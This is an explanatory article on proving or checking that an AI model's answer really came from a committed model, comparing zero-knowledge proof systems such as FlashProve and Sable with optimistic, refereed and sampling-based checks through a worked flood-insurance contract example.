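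Without a live checker, the host can try as many false proofs as it likes in private and publish the first one that passes. An error chance of one in 530 million is far too high for this, since an ordinary computer can calculate billions of hashes. Solberg therefore draws the sumcheck's random numbers from a larger field, with about 2¹²⁴ elements. The chance of a false proof passing is at most 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, including the effect of a puzzle that takes the host about a billion hashes to solve. Even after 2⁶⁰ attempts, or a billion a second for 36 years, the chance of success would be at most 2⁻⁴³, about one in nine trillion.

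### Keeping the weights secret

The proof described so far would reveal the research firm's weights to anyone who knows the river levels. The host's first-round message, 69 + 112x + 30x², is enough to work out all four weights if they are whole numbers and none is negative. Setting x to 0 gives 69, which is 21 times the first weight plus 24 times the second, so those weights must be 1 and 2. Setting x to 1 gives 211, and the same reasoning shows that the other two must be 3 and 4.

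To prevent this, the host adds random numbers that hide the message but still let the checks work. Before the first round, the host commits to a random polynomial, called a mask, and states its total, S. It then receives a random number ρ and runs the sumcheck on g plus ρ times the mask, which should add up to 280 + ρS. If the mask contributes 500 + 31x + 8x² to the first round and ρ is 2, the host sends 1,069 + 174x + 46x². When the host picks the mask at random from the whole field, this message is equally likely whatever the weights are.

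The mask does not make cheating easier. A host with a false total could state a false S to compensate, but the two errors would cancel for only one value of ρ, which the host doesn't know when it states S. The host must also disguise the final value, 8, with random numbers and use a hiding commitment to protect the parts of the stretched list that the checker sees.

A proof is *zero-knowledge* if somebody without the weights could produce a convincing imitation of it, given control over the random numbers. The real proof then can't reveal anything about the weights, because an imitation made without them looks the same. Song wants this protection to cover much more than the weights, so in FlashProve-Next the size of a proof and the time it takes to arrive must not depend on secrets such as the number of layers.

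Allen and colleagues point out that people in the blockchain business often call a proof "ZK" when they mean only that it is short. Making such a proof zero-knowledge can take little extra work. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct that does this for one family of hash-based proofs with about 3% more work.

### What the finished proof states

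The parts fit together into one statement. Let W be the weights, Com(W) the published commitment, x the input, y the output and F the model's calculation. The proof shows that:

*Given Com(W), x and y, the host knows weights W that match the commitment and satisfy y = F(W, x).*

Peng and colleagues write the equation as F(W, x) − y = 0 and divide the work among three algorithms. The first prepares public keys for a particular calculation, the second uses the secret weights to make a proof, and the third checks the proof without the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a service whose provider would publish the commitment once and return a proof with every answer.

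The proof must show that the host knows weights W that match the flood model's commitment and give 0.79. A proof that such weights exist would be nearly useless. A commitment may be only 256 bits long, and there are vastly more possible weights files than 256-bit values, so some matching file that gives 0.79 almost certainly exists, even though nobody can find it. Cryptographers define knowledge by a thought experiment in which someone can rewind the host and rerun it with different random numbers. If the host can make valid proofs, its replies in these runs must contain enough information to reconstruct W.

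For a language model, the statement needs more detail. Solberg's version includes the user's nonce, which fixes the random choice of words, and a rule for when an answer ends. Without that rule, the host could cut an answer short and still give a valid proof, because the model did produce every word up to that point. In the flood contract, x would be the four readings and the morning's nonce.

### Why a malicious host can't cheat

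This argument doesn't depend on the host being honest. The host may own the building, control the operating system and have an interposer on every memory module. If it posts 0.79 when F(W, x) is 0.83, it needs a valid proof of a false equation, and control over the machine doesn't help it find one. The same is true if an intruder replaces the weights in memory or a bit flips in the GPU. Systems based only on hashes also have no signing key to steal.

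Song describes the proof as showing that the host has a correct record of the computation, without identifying the GPU that produced it. The host could even compute the record after sending the answer, but that would take at least as much computation as running the model honestly.

The checker still has to trust a few things outside the host's control, including the hash function. If the host could find two sets of weights with the same Merkle root, it could commit to one and use the other. The security analysis of the Fiat-Shamir step also relies on the idealisation that the hash function's outputs are truly random.

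The checking program must also be correct. If its author forgot the table for remainders, it would accept 143 = 16 × 3 + 95. Solberg tested the system with forged proofs that exploit numbers wrapping round. The finished checker rejects them, but it would have accepted one if a certain limit had been 15 instead of 14.

Finally, the commitment and the other public settings must come from someone other than the host. The checker needs reference values for the weights, the lookup tables and the model's fixed constants. If the host could supply its own tables, it could prove a run in which ReLU turned 2 into 0. The checker must also supply x. For a language model, this requires the full input, including any system prompt, because a proof for a longer input proves a different statement.

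### Why the model has to use whole numbers

The equation y = F(W, x) makes sense only if F has one exact answer. Most models use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps matters. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

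A GPU splits long sums among many small processors. The order in which it adds the parts can depend on the chip, the software and the number of other requests in the batch. Two correct runs with the same weights and input may therefore give slightly different results. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one token, which may change every later token.

Proof systems usually avoid this by defining an integer version of the model. Solberg's version stores each weight as a whole number from −127 to 127, with a separate scale. A sum in one of its ordinary layers has at most 32,768 products, so it can't exceed 32,768 × 127² = 528,515,072, which is about a quarter of p and too small to wrap round. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, and each rounding step follows a fixed rule. The program that makes the lookup tables recalculates values close to a rounding boundary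 using 60 digits, so that every computer produces the same tables.

The host then has to answer users with the integer version. If it served the ordinary model and proved the integer one, their answers would sometimes differ, and an honest host could not prove the answer it had given. These failures could also leak information, because whether the host can make a proof would depend on secret values inside the model. Song objects that the integer version "is not what runs" on commercial services.

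FlashProve-Next instead commits to the floating-point model and checks random blocks of the computation, allowing for rounding. The proof recalculates each sampled block from that block's own recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next. The provider can keep its normal software, but the guarantee is weaker. With the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the work wrong and still pass. If half or more is wrong, each random sample has at least an even chance of hitting a bad block, so 105 samples all miss with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth takes 691 samples in each of three categories of work.

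Song is not guaranteed to catch small changes to the output after an otherwise honest run. A chatbot's users might accept that, but a bribed host could stop the flood contract from paying by changing 0.83 to 0.79. The research firm would do better to convert its model to whole-number arithmetic before publishing the commitment, and to test that version against past floods. Every machine would then produce the same forecast. The model could report its probability in ten-thousandths, and the contract would pay for any result above 8,000.

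## What do these proofs cost, and what do they leave unproved?

Proofs for small models are quick to generate. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of published figures, cites a small neural network that takes about 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove. If the flood model is about that size, the host can prove each morning's forecast in under a second.

The same multiple is a serious expense for a company that runs large language models on thousands of GPUs. Published multiples also need checking. The paper that reports those two timings gives the increase as around 1,000 times, but noze points out that 0.6 divided by 0.008 is 75.

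### Earlier systems and what they left out

Solberg reports that in 2024 a system called zkLLM took under fifteen minutes to prove each inference by language models with up to 13 billion weights. A year later, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a system for much smaller models. It proves an inference by GPT-2, from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Neither zkGPT nor zkLLM proved a complete reply. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) describe zkGPT as a partial implementation that covers a single token, and say zkLLM covers only certain components, such as softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Several of them work for Lagrange Labs, which developed the rival system DeepProve, but their objection is about scope and doesn't depend on anyone's timings.

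*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) measured zkGPT on a machine with 192 processor cores. Proving 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds it took to compute the response. Using more than 16 threads didn't help, because the threads were waiting for data from memory. Going from 64 tokens to 256 raised peak memory use from 240.5 to 532.4 gigabytes.

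Their remedy is to split the proof into pieces. One piece might cover the first six layers of the network and another the next six. The host commits once to the numbers that pass between them, and both pieces use that commitment, so the second can't start from different numbers. Making the pieces at the same time on separate processors was up to 6.84 times faster. Making them one after another reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1.

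DeepProve covers every token the model generates. A language model normally writes a reply one token at a time and stores intermediate results as it goes, which is awkward to prove. Gailly and colleagues instead prove that the finished text matches the model's choices. If the reply is "the river will rise", the proof has to show that the model chooses "the" after the prompt, "river" after the prompt and "the", and so on. The model can process all these positions in a single pass because the text already exists.

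With this method, DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google. Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

### FlashProve and Sable

Two systems from late 2026 work at the scale of models that companies sell. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, a kind of model that uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 17 billion. The proving work grows with those 17 billion weights, not all 400 billion. The program also loads the weights one layer at a time from the computer's main memory, so it needs only one GPU and about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

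Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier system to prove this model needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. That is about 5,700 times as long per token as FlashProve takes, without adjusting for any difference in hardware.

Solberg's Sable proves Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that uses all its weights for every token. The two systems make different promises:

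| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | One NVIDIA H100 | One NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 |
| One request | 58.8 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Several requests together | 24 in about 221 seconds, or 111 tokens a second | 4 in 253 seconds, or 65 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one core |
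| What a proof covers | By default, one token | The whole reply, including where it stops |
| How the model chooses tokens | Always the most probable one | The most probable one, or at random from a fixed seed |
| Longest context | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Are the weights hidden? | Yes | No |

FlashProve's speed of 111 tokens a second counts every token the model processes, including those in the user's prompt. According to Solberg, the proof by default takes a text of up to 1,024 tokens as given and checks only the next token. A host could therefore write the first 299 tokens of a reply with a cheaper model and prove only that Llama 4 Maverick would have produced the 300th.

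To check a 300-token reply this way, the user would need 300 proofs, which would take up 5.6 gigabytes and take about 85 minutes to check. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but its test is looser than requiring each token to be the most probable one, so the host has some choice of words. Neither setting detects whether the host has cut a reply short.

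Sable gives a stronger guarantee, but its proofs reveal information about the weights, so it suits open models. The proofs are also far too large to send with every chat message. Solberg wants to replace each one with a short proof that the original passes its check, which could also hide the weights. So far, Solberg has reduced the checker's hashing from 17.8 million steps to 4.2 million and built the part of the prover that handles those steps. At 2.8 microseconds per step, that part alone would take about 12 seconds. The rest of the prover has not been built yet.

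### How much more than ordinary serving?

Pogorelec reports that proving with FlashProve takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. To prove every request, a company would need about 72 GPUs making proofs for each GPU answering users.

The comparison is with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running on eight H100s with 8-bit numbers. Song notes that the comparison uses the time for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt. Prefill handles many tokens at once, so it is much faster per token than writing a reply. A multiple of 72 implies that each GPU was reading about 8,000 tokens a second. The multiple for proving every token would be lower when compared with the slower work of writing, while the default proof, which checks one token, looks much worse.

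Solberg reports a lower multiple, 41 to 50, but measures it against its own program running the whole-number version of the model. If that program is slower than a commercial one, the real overhead is higher. Comparing the two systems by time per token and per weight used avoids this problem. On that measure, Solberg finds FlashProve about as fast as Sable's proofs of ordinary models, even though FlashProve also hides the weights. On a mixture of experts, it finds FlashProve 6 to 11 times faster.

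The cost of a proof is small for an important answer but large for a chatbot reply. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, a FlashProve request costs about 4 cents on its own and 0.6 cents in a batch of 24. Larger batches save little more. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a batch of 64 reached 123 tokens a second but was unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

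The provider also has to commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes, and must do so again after about 16 million requests. One GPU making proofs would take nearly five years to reach that limit, while a service with a thousand would reach it in less than two days.

Proving only some requests takes less computation. If users demanded proof of one answer in a hundred, choosing which after receiving the answers, proving would add slightly less GPU time than serving all the requests takes. A host that substituted another model for one request in ten would have about a 63% chance of being asked to prove a substituted answer within 1,000 requests. That risk deters a company with a reputation to lose, but proving only a sample doesn't suit the flood contract, where a single false answer is worth 50,000 euros.

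FlashProve makes its proofs after the model replies, so a user who reads an answer immediately has to wait minutes to learn whether to trust it. That delay is acceptable for the flood contract. *Maverick (2026)*, which is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, avoids the delay by having the user's computer check the server's matrix multiplications as they arrive. This adds no work for the server, but in tests with Llama 4 the user's computer needed up to 7 gigabytes of memory, far more than a smart contract has.

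### Attestable's unpublished proof system

A startup called Attestable announced 20 million dollars of funding in August 2026 and said it had solved the problem of making zero-knowledge proofs practical, which it wrote had been "considered impossible." Its technical post, as quoted by noze, reports that for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, the system proves 53 tokens a second for a single text of 16,000 tokens and 77 a second for four texts of 4,000. It reports that proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB and take 157 to 648 milliseconds each to check.

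If these figures hold up, Attestable's proofs are much smaller than FlashProve's or Sable's and take a fraction of the time to check. Nobody outside the company can confirm the figures yet, because as of 12 August there was nothing for outsiders to run. The post also doesn't name the proof system, analyse its soundness or state how much memory the prover needs.

The post claims less than the announcement. It calls the measurements "alpha results" and gives a context limit of 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B can handle. It also says that the system converts matrix multiplications to 8-bit whole numbers but proves the other operations in floating point. Attestable's users would therefore also get a modified version of the model.

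### What the whole-number version gets wrong

A provider that proves a whole-number version of its model has to serve that version, so any loss of accuracy affects every user. Converting Qwen2.5-32B to whole numbers changed its most likely next token at nearly 14% of positions. Solberg also found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose by 8.3%. The model therefore gave the correct next token about 8% less probability on average.

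About a third of this loss comes from storing the attention mechanism's queries and keys with only 8 bits. These numbers determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. On two newer Qwen3 models, Solberg divided the precision between queries and keys more carefully, which removed 53% of the extra perplexity in one model and 23% in the other without adding work to the proof.

A changed token often leaves the meaning the same, so tests of whole tasks are more informative. Both Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and within 1.7 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), differences that many customers would accept.

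FlashProve's version chose a different token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These rates look better than Sable's, but the models differ, and some of FlashProve's mismatches may come from the 4-bit weights it starts with. Anthropic reported no task benchmarks. Even at 6.8%, a 100-token reply would rarely match the original model's word for word, about once in 1,100 replies if each position were independent.

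### Proving a random part of the real computation

FlashProve-Next avoids the whole-number version by checking random blocks of the floating-point computation, with an allowance for rounding. While the model runs normally, small additions to the serving software record the numbers that pass between blocks. When the reply is finished, a separate program commits to this record. A hash of the commitment then selects the blocks to prove, favoring those that take more computation.

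The provider can see which blocks the hash selects before publishing anything. If those blocks would expose it, the provider can change a random number in the record to get a new selection. Song draws 105 samples from each of three categories of work, which allows for these retries. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, a provider that did half the work wrongly would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of escaping detection.

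A provider that skips just under half of the committed computation, or replaces just under half of the tokens, still counts as compliant. Song argues that the common ways of saving money are cruder and exceed this limit. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong. Compressing the numbers in all the matrix multiplications made 68% of the computation wrong by a simple count, and all of it wrong by the stricter count that Song uses.

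A cheat below the threshold can still be caught by chance if a single wrong block in the sample makes the proof fail. With 40% of the work wrong, 105 samples would all miss it about once in 2 × 10²³ attempts. Small cheats are the practical problem, because with 5% wrong, about one attempt in 220 succeeds, and a computer can make that many attempts. A stricter threshold helps, but setting it at a tenth multiplies the computation needed for proving by about 6.6.

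Some cheats skip much more work than is counted as wrong. A dishonest host could replace the model's intermediate results for the prompt with zeros from the sixth of its 80 layers onwards. The later layers would then be consistent with the zeros. Song estimates that this skips 92% of the computation on the prompt, while only about 4% of the work counts as wrong. Song excludes this attack from the guarantee as exotic, because the host would have to build it specially to fool the proof system. Nobody has measured how it affects the answers.

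FlashProve-Next is also at an earlier stage than FlashProve. Proving an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time, even with only 153 samples in total. Using so few samples is safe only when someone other than the provider supplies the randomness used to select them. Song has not yet completed the argument that this version of the proof hides the weights. However, the rounding allowance produced no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication from five models.

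### Checked in Lean

A mistake in the design of a proof system could let a host prove anything. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team turned to formal verification partly because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team stated the main security properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. The properties are that honest proofs pass, false ones fail, and no proof reveals the weights.

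The project includes two programs for checking proofs. The C++ program is fast and meant for everyday use. The other, written in Lean, is slow, but Lean establishes that it accepts only the statements covered by the soundness theorem. Pogorelec reports that the two programs agreed on every test proof.

Anthropic warns that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code may differ. Suppose the C++ program left the claimed total out of the hash that produces the random numbers. The Lean theorem would still be correct, but the program would accept false totals. The C++ and slow programs would still agree on honest proofs, so only a forged proof would reveal the mistake. For a payment of 50,000 euros, it would be worth running the slow program as well.

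No one has formally verified the program that makes the proofs. A bug in that program can't make a sound checker accept a false answer, but it could make honest proofs fail, or leak the model's weights by using the same random mask twice.

Someone also has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they describe the intended property. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe Llama 4 Maverick. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, advises readers to test AI-generated Lean code before relying on it and notes that Lean has had a soundness bug. The advice also applies to FlashProve-Next, even though its 28 Lean files contain none of the placeholders that Lean allows for missing proofs. Their absence is reassuring about the proofs but doesn't show that the theorems state the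 intended property.

### Staying silent

Even if all of this works and the host can't prove a false forecast, the insurer can still bribe it to compute 0.83 and post nothing. No nonce or commitment can force the host to post the forecast.

The contract must specify what happens if the host stays silent. If silence means no payout, the insurer has a reason to bribe the host to stay silent on wet mornings, and if silence triggers a payout, the owner has a reason to do the same on dry ones. Sending the claim to an adjuster is fairer, as long as the host also loses a deposit larger than any likely bribe.

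Proofs offer a better remedy than attestation when the host fails to post a result. A proof is valid whoever made it, so the contract can accept one from anyone who has the weights. If the host posts nothing by nine o'clock, the research firm can run the model on its own computer and post the proof itself. To block the result, the insurer would have to bribe both the host and the research firm.

A host might also blame a missing proof on a technical fault. Song's target for FlashProve-Next is for an honest service to fail to produce a proof at most once in about a million answers. At that rate, with one forecast a day, two failures in a wet month would be hard to explain as bad luck.

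### Trying again until the answer suits

If the model uses random numbers, the host can run it many times and prove only the answer it likes. Suppose one random seed in ten gives a forecast below 0.8 on the wet morning. In 44 runs with different seeds, the host has a 99% chance of finding one. At a proving overhead of 72 times, those runs take less GPU time than the single proof it needs.

If a nonce determines the seed, the host cannot try different seeds and choose among the replies. In Sable, the seed comes from a number that the user sends, so another run gives the same reply. A nonce that only appears in the proof would not help, because the host could include the same nonce whichever seed it chose. FlashProve's default setting always requires the most probable token, so the host has no randomness to exploit.

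In FlashProve-Next, the provider contributes a nonce of its own and can try several. One way to prevent this is to make the provider commit to its nonce before it sees the other side's. In the flood case, the host would post C = H(*r*, *s*), where *s* is its secret number and *r* hides it. The contract would then issue its nonce N, and the model would have to use the seed H(*s*, N). The host can't change *s* after seeing N, and an owner who influenced N couldn't predict its effect without knowing *s*. The host can still refuse to reveal *s* if it dislikes the forecast, but it would then lose its deposit, as it would for any other silence.

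### Choosing the question

A proof shows what the model outputs for a specified input, but the host may be the one who specifies it. A chatbot user's software therefore has to check that the host has not added anything to the prompt. Outside tools, such as web search, can also bring false information into the input, and Song does not claim that a proof shows their results to be true.

A host can manipulate the result as effectively by choosing among genuine inputs as by choosing among seeds. If the water agency signs readings every hour and the flood contract accepts any less than three hours old, the host can run the model on each set and prove only the lowest forecast. Neither a nonce nor committed randomness would prevent this. The contract has to specify the hour in advance and reject proofs about any other readings.

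### Acting on a different answer

A host can prove one answer and use another. Suppose the insurer's staff handle claims by hand. The host could prove the approved model's forecast of 0.83 but show the staff 0.79 from a cheaper model. The proof would still be valid, and the owner wouldn't get paid.

The flood contract avoids this because it reads the forecast only from the statement that the proof covers and moves the money itself. The same rule could protect any software that checks a proof before it acts, such as a program that sends orders to a stock exchange. It doesn't cover actions taken without a check, so if the exchange also accepts orders without proofs, the host can send those.

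FlashProve can't prove that a company ran no other model, which limits one of its proposed uses. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development, and Razzaq lists enforcing rules that allow only approved models as a use. A company could give a regulator any number of valid proofs from an approved model while running an unapproved one on other machines. To rule that out, the regulator would have to know about all the company's chips and account for the time each one spent working.

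## Can re-running a sample of the work replace a proof?

Re-running a model roughly doubles the GPU time an answer takes, while a FlashProve proof takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. Re-running only a sample of the work takes even less. But someone other than the host has to do the checking, and they must be able to tell a false answer from an honest one that rounding has changed slightly.

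### A result that stands unless somebody objects

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applies to AI a method that some blockchain systems already use for ordinary transactions. The host runs the model, posts the result to the ledger and puts down a deposit. The contract accepts the result unless somebody challenges it within a set period. Challengers also put down deposits, and whoever is wrong loses theirs. The method is called optimistic because it treats every result as correct until someone disputes it.

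The contract has to settle a dispute without running the model. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices on Ethereum would take over 3 billion gas, which is 50 full blocks at the limit of late 2025. Instead, the two sides look for the first step at which their runs differ. Suppose the flood model takes eight steps. The host and the warehouse owner start from the same weights and readings, but the host ends with 0.79 and the owner with 0.83. They compare Merkle roots of the computer's memory at the halfway point, then keep halving the part in dispute:

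| Round | Compare after step | Roots | First difference is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Same | Steps 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 6 | Different | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 5 | Same | Step 6 |

The contract runs only step 6, starting from the memory both sides accepted after step 5, and the result shows who is right. A dispute over a run of a billion steps takes only 30 rounds.

The steps are instructions for a simple simulated processor, which is slow and can hold only 4 gigabytes in memory. Conway and colleagues therefore narrow the dispute in two phases. In the first, both sides can use GPUs to find the disputed operation in the network, such as one matrix multiplication. Only the second phase uses the simulated processor. With this design, a 26-gigabyte version of Llama with 7 billion weights runs on an ordinary computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Comparing the two sides' results needs no allowance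 for rounding, because the software uses fixed-precision arithmetic.

The main drawback is the wait. Chan and colleagues put the usual challenge period at seven days, which rules the method out for a chatbot. The warehouse owner could probably accept a payout that arrives a week late.

### Who will do the checking?

One honest checker is enough to defeat a false result, provided it has a reason to do the checking. If each of ten checkers has an independent 50% chance of being dishonest, all ten will be dishonest about one time in a thousand.

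Checking costs money and pays only when it exposes a cheat. If hosts rarely cheat, checkers stop checking, and cheating becomes safe. In Conway and colleagues' model, a checker spends C on each check, earns R for exposing a cheat and loses L if a cheat succeeds. A self-interested checker stops once the share of false answers falls below C/(R + L). If a check costs a tenth of a cent and R + L is 10 dollars, a host can cheat on slightly fewer than one answer in 10,000 without anyone checking.

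The paper's remedy, the attention challenge, penalises checkers who don't check. Before revealing the answer, the host posts a hash of the answer and its own address. Each checker hashes the answer with the checker's address and must respond publicly if the result is below a threshold. Only someone who knows the answer can tell whether to respond, and a checker who wrongly stays silent pays a penalty. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of having to respond, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the cost of a check. In the paper's example, the chance is 0.1%, the penalty is 1 dollar and the check costs 0.1 cents. Checking only breaks even at these values, so the penalty would have to be slightly larger.

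The flood contract couldn't use this remedy unchanged. A probability in ten-thousandths has only 10,001 possible values, so a lazy checker could hash each one with the host's address, find the match, and learn the host's answer without running the model. Hashing the intermediate values along with the answer would prevent this. But the insurer and the owner hardly need the extra incentive to re-run the model every morning, because a false forecast could cost either of them 50,000 euros. They would, however, need the research firm to give them the weights or run the model for them.

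### Two providers and a referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses refereed delegation, in which the customer hires at least two providers from the start. If their answers match, the customer accepts them. If not, a referee, which can be the customer's own modest computer, finds the first operation on which the providers disagree.

The providers send the referee hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the agreed model. If they disagree about an operation's inputs, it checks Merkle proofs or the record of the earlier operation. The referee has to repeat an operation only when the outputs differ, and repeating it takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

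An honest provider always wins a dispute, but if both providers cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's false answer. If they cheat in the same way, no dispute arises, so the insurer could get its 0.79 by bribing both. Arun and colleagues recommend choosing providers that are unlikely to collude or to depend on the same data centre. Their referee can't yet run as a smart contract on Ethereum, which has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

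### Why honest machines disagree

Refereed delegation also fails if rounding gives two honest providers different results. To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. They measured how much longer inference took than with standard software:

| Model | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 74% |
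| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% |

With two providers, an answer from the largest model would take about four times the GPU time of a single ordinary run. The tests used 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time. Commercial services often use shorter numbers and spread a model over several GPUs, so the overhead would probably be higher compared with those services.

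The host may not need to slow down. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, finds that most of the apparent randomness is predictable. The circuits of each GPU model add small groups of numbers in a fixed order. The software then combines the groups in a way that depends partly on the size of the matrices. That size depends on how many requests the GPU processes together, so an answer can change slightly when the service is busy. In the experiments, answers varied with the number of other requests but not with their content.

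Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran two widely used inference programs, unmodified, on rented NVIDIA GPUs. Repeated runs matched to the last bit if the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions were some models with weights stored as whole numbers, where one piece of software added parts of a sum in whatever order they arrived.

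A host that avoids such software therefore needs to record only one changing number, the batch size at each step, for a checker to repeat its work exactly. The checker doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In a test on one of the main components of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million values. The program doesn't yet handle mixtures of experts, the design most leading models use.

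Another solution is software that gives the same result at any batch size. According to Cankaya, a version by Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the version it uses with its V4 models.

### Comparing traces of the computation

A checker can also accept small differences and look for large ones. *TOPLOC* (2025) does this with a compact record of the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. The record uses a locality-sensitive hash, which lets a checker recognise that two sets of values are nearly the same, whereas a tiny rounding difference would completely change an ordinary hash.

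The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 33 kilobytes for 4,096 tokens, compared with 141 megabytes for one of Sable's proofs. In tests on different hardware and software configurations, the method detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or number format and never flagged an honest run. Tests that check only the model's answers often miss a change of number format.

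Checking text is much faster than generating it, because the checker can process the finished text in one pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with the help of computers its developers didn't control. The developers used *TOPLOC* to check the text those computers generated, up to 100 times faster than it was produced. They could reduce the computation further by checking only random batches. They rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work.

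A matching record of activations doesn't prove that the real model wrote the reply, though. A host could write the reply with a cheaper model, run the finished text once through the real model, and submit those activations. They would match the checker's re-run even though the real model would have chosen different words. The checker must therefore also test the choice of words, and *INTELLECT-2* includes a separate check for this.

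*DiFR* (2025) tests the words of the model's reply directly. The host and the checker agree on the weights, number format, sampling settings and random seed. The checker then runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model and measures how far the reply departs from what that copy predicts under those settings.

As a simplified example, suppose the model writes "rise" whenever the next random number is below the probability it gives that word. The seed produces 0.6199. The checker's GPU calculates a probability of 0.6200 and expects "rise", but the host's calculates 0.6198 and writes "fall". Rounding can explain this mismatch, but it couldn't if the checker had calculated 0.9. The checker combines the evidence from many tokens and compares the total with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more cheating but wrongly accuses more hosts. Cankaya objects that statistical tests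 can limit how much a host hides within the tolerance, but can't reduce it to zero.

### Opening a random path through the run

Both checks require the checker to have the weights. Anchuri and colleagues avoid this with two commitments, one to the weights of the agreed model and one to every activation in a particular run. The checker then picks a random value in the final layer. The host reveals that value, all the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them, with Merkle proofs for each. The checker recalculates the value, picks one of its inputs at random and repeats the process, working back layer by layer to the user's input.

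If the host ran a different model, its activations should be inconsistent with the committed weights somewhere along the path. The group compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights are very similar, on 25 texts. The average difference was about 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last. The checker therefore follows a path through every layer, because a single random value might come from an early layer, where the models hardly differ. The group also tried to forge activations by gradually adjusting them towards a chosen output. None of the forgeries came close to passing on any of about 3.5 million paths.

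The method is much faster than zkLLM, but it exposes parts of the model. On a desktop computer with an RTX 3090, committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. The revealed values, weights and Merkle proofs came to about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

The guarantee is much weaker against a host that tampers with a run of the right model. Suppose the flood model's last hidden layer has 64 values, and the host changes one of them to make the output 0.79 without altering any earlier values. The checker's random path goes through the altered value only one time in 64, and every calculation on any other path is correct. In a layer of 4,096 values, the main width of Llama-2-7B, the checker would need about 12,000 random paths for a 95% chance of finding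 the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

### Checking one answer in twenty

All these checks become cheaper if the checker examines only a random sample. Suppose a chatbot company cheats on 10% of 1,000 responses, and a checker examines 5% of them. Each response has a 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 chance of being both false and checked. The chance of catching the company at least once is:

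1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

A deposit can make cheating unprofitable. If a host has a 5% chance of being caught, gains *g* when it isn't, and loses a deposit *S* when it is, its average profit per cheat is 0.95*g* − 0.05*S*. Cheating loses money on average when *S* exceeds 19*g*, so deterring a cheat that saves one cent takes a deposit of more than 19 cents. The threshold is the same for a host that keeps cheating until it loses its deposit, because on average it succeeds 19 times first.

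Re-running a sample works only if the host can't predict which answers the checker will examine. The sample must be drawn after the host has committed to its answers, using randomness the host can't influence. FlashProve-Next has to draw extra samples because its provider can retry the draw in private. The host must also be unable to withdraw its deposit before the check is finished.

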